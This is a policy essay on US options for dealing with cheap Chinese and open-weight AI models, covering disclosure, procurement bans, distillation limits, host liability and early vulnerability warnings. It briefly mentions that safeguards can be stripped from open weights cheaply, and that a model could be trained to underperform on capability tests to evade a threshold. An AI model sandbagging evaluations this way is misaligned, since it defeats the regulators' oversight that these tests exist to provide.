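In November the Trump administration was considering a rule that would make American companies that use Chinese models say so on their websites. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, officials hoped to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear how much support the plan had.

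Disclosure would make trailing models slightly less attractive. In the earlier example, a buyer who loses $4 from each failure would pay up to $1.10 a task for the frontier model. If disclosing its use of a Chinese model cost that buyer 10 cents a task in lost goodwill, it would pay up to $1.20.

This rule is flawed because a model's nationality reveals little about how safely a company uses it. Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. The company says it uses only a few Chinese models, all through approved American providers that keep the data separate. That addresses the risk of sending customer data to China, but not the risk of hidden flaws in the model. A useful disclosure would therefore include who hosts the model and what safeguards are in place.

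The House committees made a similar proposal in their November report, under the heading "Know What Is Running". They had spent seven months investigating why companies such as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the maker of Cursor) use Chinese models, and found much of this use hard to track. They also recommended building an American alternative, sharing threat information, strengthening defences, penalising illicit extraction and setting lasting rules with allies.

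Procurement bans would go further, but only for government suppliers. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. Zhou reports that a section of the Senate's defence bill would apply a similar ban to the Pentagon. The section names ten Chinese companies and also covers "derivative models", which include models distilled from a Chinese model or merged with one. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October.

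These bans would let frontier developers charge federal suppliers more, but would not apply to the rest of the market. They could improve security in sensitive systems, but the definition of a derivative would be hard to apply. A supplier might not know that one of its contractors had trained a small model partly on Qwen's answers, and a strict reading could exclude American open models trained on the outputs of Chinese ones.

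### American open models

The House committees found that the United States has no open-weight model that matches Chinese ones on price and performance. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

Developers of open-weight models can already raise private money. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October. Nvidia gains from cheap models because people run them on its chips. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, argues that Western developers should be able to distil American frontier models lawfully, instead of building on Chinese models that were allegedly distilled from them without permission.

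A good American open model would lower frontier prices as a Chinese one does, and perhaps more, because it would also attract buyers who distrust Chinese software. The House committees therefore want two policies with opposing effects on frontier revenue: subsidies for American open models, which would reduce it, and limits on distillation, which would protect it.

American weights aren't automatically safer, either. The committees estimate that someone can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars in computing power, and an American origin wouldn't prevent that. Beam is almost certainly outside the state rules too, because it activates 23 billion parameters for each token and, by the usual approximation, its pretraining would have needed about 725 trillion tokens to cross the threshold in state law. A government that paid for an open model could make independent testing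 a condition of the grant and refuse to let the developer publish weights with dangerous abilities.

### A shared model for middle powers

Garicano and Saa-Requejo want Europe and other middle powers to pay for an open-weight model that stays one or two tiers behind the frontier. The model would guarantee them a usable alternative if a single company locked in the market or a government rationed access to the best models. They wrote this in May 2026, the month before the Commerce Department's order rationed access in this way.

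They think the project is probably affordable because it wouldn't have to be first. If compute needs fall tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a coalition could match a $1.5 billion frontier run a year later for about $150 million. If research and failed experiments cost another nine times that, the total would be $1.5 billion. Private investment in Chinese AI was $12.4 billion in 2025, according to the figures Garicano and Saa-Requejo use.

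Their readers raised good objections. One asked them why Europe should spend heavily to join a contest they expect to be unprofitable, when it could instead support companies that use American models. Another, who had co-written an earlier proposal for a "CERN for AI", doubted any strategy that relied on open models, because Chinese ones seemed to be falling further behind.

Safety is a bigger problem. Garicano and Saa-Requejo would keep the weights open by default, while the earlier proposal would close the model as it became more capable. A model a year behind the frontier in 2027 could easily match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. The coalition could still get most of the economic benefit if its members hosted the more dangerous versions themselves and published the weights of the others.

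### Rules for capabilities, hosts and users

Tech Policy Press argues that a developer should have to reduce its model's risks to acceptable levels whether or not it publishes the weights. A rule based on capability would put this into practice. For example, a rule for models that score above 50% on ExploitBench would have covered Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 but not GLM-5.2, regardless of their developers' revenue.

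Such a rule would raise costs for small developers of powerful models and hardly affect anyone else's prices. Its weakness is that test scores depend on the software and token budget that testers give a model, and a developer could train its model to do badly on the test to stay under the threshold. Regulators would need private tests and a margin for error. A rule that required permission to publish could also conflict with free-speech law. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

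Regulators can enforce rules more easily on companies that host models than on developers in Beijing. A host with American customers has assets and contracts in the United States, so a law could require it to screen requests, check the identity of customers who want hacking help and report incidents. If these requirements added 10% to the price of Kimi K3 at its busiest host, output would cost $10.56 instead of $9.60, still about a quarter of Fable 5.2's price.

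A host rule would achieve more for larger models, which are harder to run privately. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes and needs at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so most criminals would find it easier to rent access from a host. But GLM-5.3 would fit on two or three such chips, so an attacker could run it privately. Cloud companies that rent out chips could check their customers too, but they often can't see which model a customer runs.

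Policymakers in Washington have discussed a harsher version, which would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models, according to a September article in Lawfare. Making hosts liable because a model is Chinese would probably drive hosts out of the market and raise prices, while requiring them to provide reasonable safeguards would leave careful hosts in business.

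Rules for users make the most sense where a company uses AI on other people's behalf. If a bank's agent sends money to a fraudster, the bank should pay whether it used Claude or DeepSeek. This liability would raise the effective price of a less reliable model and reward frontier developers fairly for better security. It would do nothing about users who mean to cause harm.

### Using the time

Under all these measures, a dangerous capability still appears at the frontier some time before it spreads to everyone else. Defenders need to know about the capability on the day it appears. A law could require the frontier developer to alert government and the companies that maintain important software, and to give them early access to the model.

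In an illustrative timetable, defenders need four weeks to find the flaws, six to write fixes and ten for users to install them. That adds up to 20 weeks, about three more than four months allows. Two more months would give them about 26 weeks, which is enough. They could also finish in time if users installed the fixes in seven weeks instead of ten, which wouldn't require anyone's cooperation in China.

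This proposal has few opponents, and the House committees recommend something close to it. It barely affects prices, and it helps even if every attempt to slow followers fails. Its main limitation is that it suits cyber threats better than others. Software companies can fix a flaw in weeks, but there is no comparable fix for people's vulnerability to a new pathogen.

### Could exclusivity pay for safety?

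The comparison with drugs suggests rewarding frontier developers for safety work with a legally protected period like the one the Hatch-Waxman Act gives developers of new drugs. American drug law already has a similar arrangement, in which a company can earn six extra months of exclusivity by running FDA-requested trials in children.

The deal would be expensive in AI. Suppose protection had restored the whole $600 million that lower prices cost Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, and the law had required the company to spend a tenth of it on safety. Buyers would have paid $600 million to fund $60 million of safety work, or $10 for every $1 of work. A direct grant would cost taxpayers about $1 for the same amount. Without a spending rule, the money would probably go into the next training run. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect developers to reinvest every dollar to stay ahead.

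The law's scope would also be hard to define, because a trailing model isn't a copy in the way a generic drug is. Evaluators can differ by months over how far a model trails, so the parties would argue over whether it infringed. Protection against every model of equal capability would block OpenAI whenever Anthropic reached that capability first, and would end the rivalry that brought prices down in September. No court could enforce the law against a file that people had already copied around the world.

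A narrower right would be more workable. For a fixed period, the law could forbid anyone to train a competing model on another model's outputs without permission, while leaving independent development legal. This resembles drug law's protection of clinical trial data. Developers' terms of service already ban such training, so a statute would mainly add penalties, and it would face the same detection problems as sanctions.

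### Whose interests do the warnings serve?

Critics say the low price of open models is why frontier developers call them dangerous. In July the investor Bill Gurley wrote that treating open models as a danger to be licensed and contained goes against free-market principles. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, objects that Washington calls it fair use when American labs train on the world's writing but an attack when Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models. Fortune (2026) reported the same complaint about Anthropic and OpenAI.

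Anthropic responds that distilled models approach the frontier without equally strong safeguards. In October it also said that turning distillers away had cost it meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens, and that the industry's incentives favour doing nothing because distillers are paying customers. Fedasiuk's distinction helps the company answer the charge of hypocrisy, because opening thousands of fake accounts to get around a ban is fraud whether or not training on books is legal.

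The lost revenue is weaker evidence of good faith than it looks, because a company that cared only about profit might also turn away customers who were using its product to build a cheaper rival. Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to develop competing models, even if the competitor has excellent safeguards. Willison (2026) noted that in June the company announced hidden measures to make Fable 5 less effective at that work, which it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. These restrictions protect Anthropic's margins, and they may also protect the public.

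The critics also have commercial interests. Jensen Huang said in July that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models when they are better value, and his company, Nvidia, was selling the chips those models run on.

Government testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually good at hacking, so the safety claim doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Motives matter more in judging the remedy. Restricting GLM-5.3 for its hacking skills but not an equally capable closed model would need a further reason, such as the ease of stripping safeguards from published weights. If a rule restricted every cheap open model, including those capable only of routine tasks like sorting invoices, it would mostly protect frontier developers from competition.
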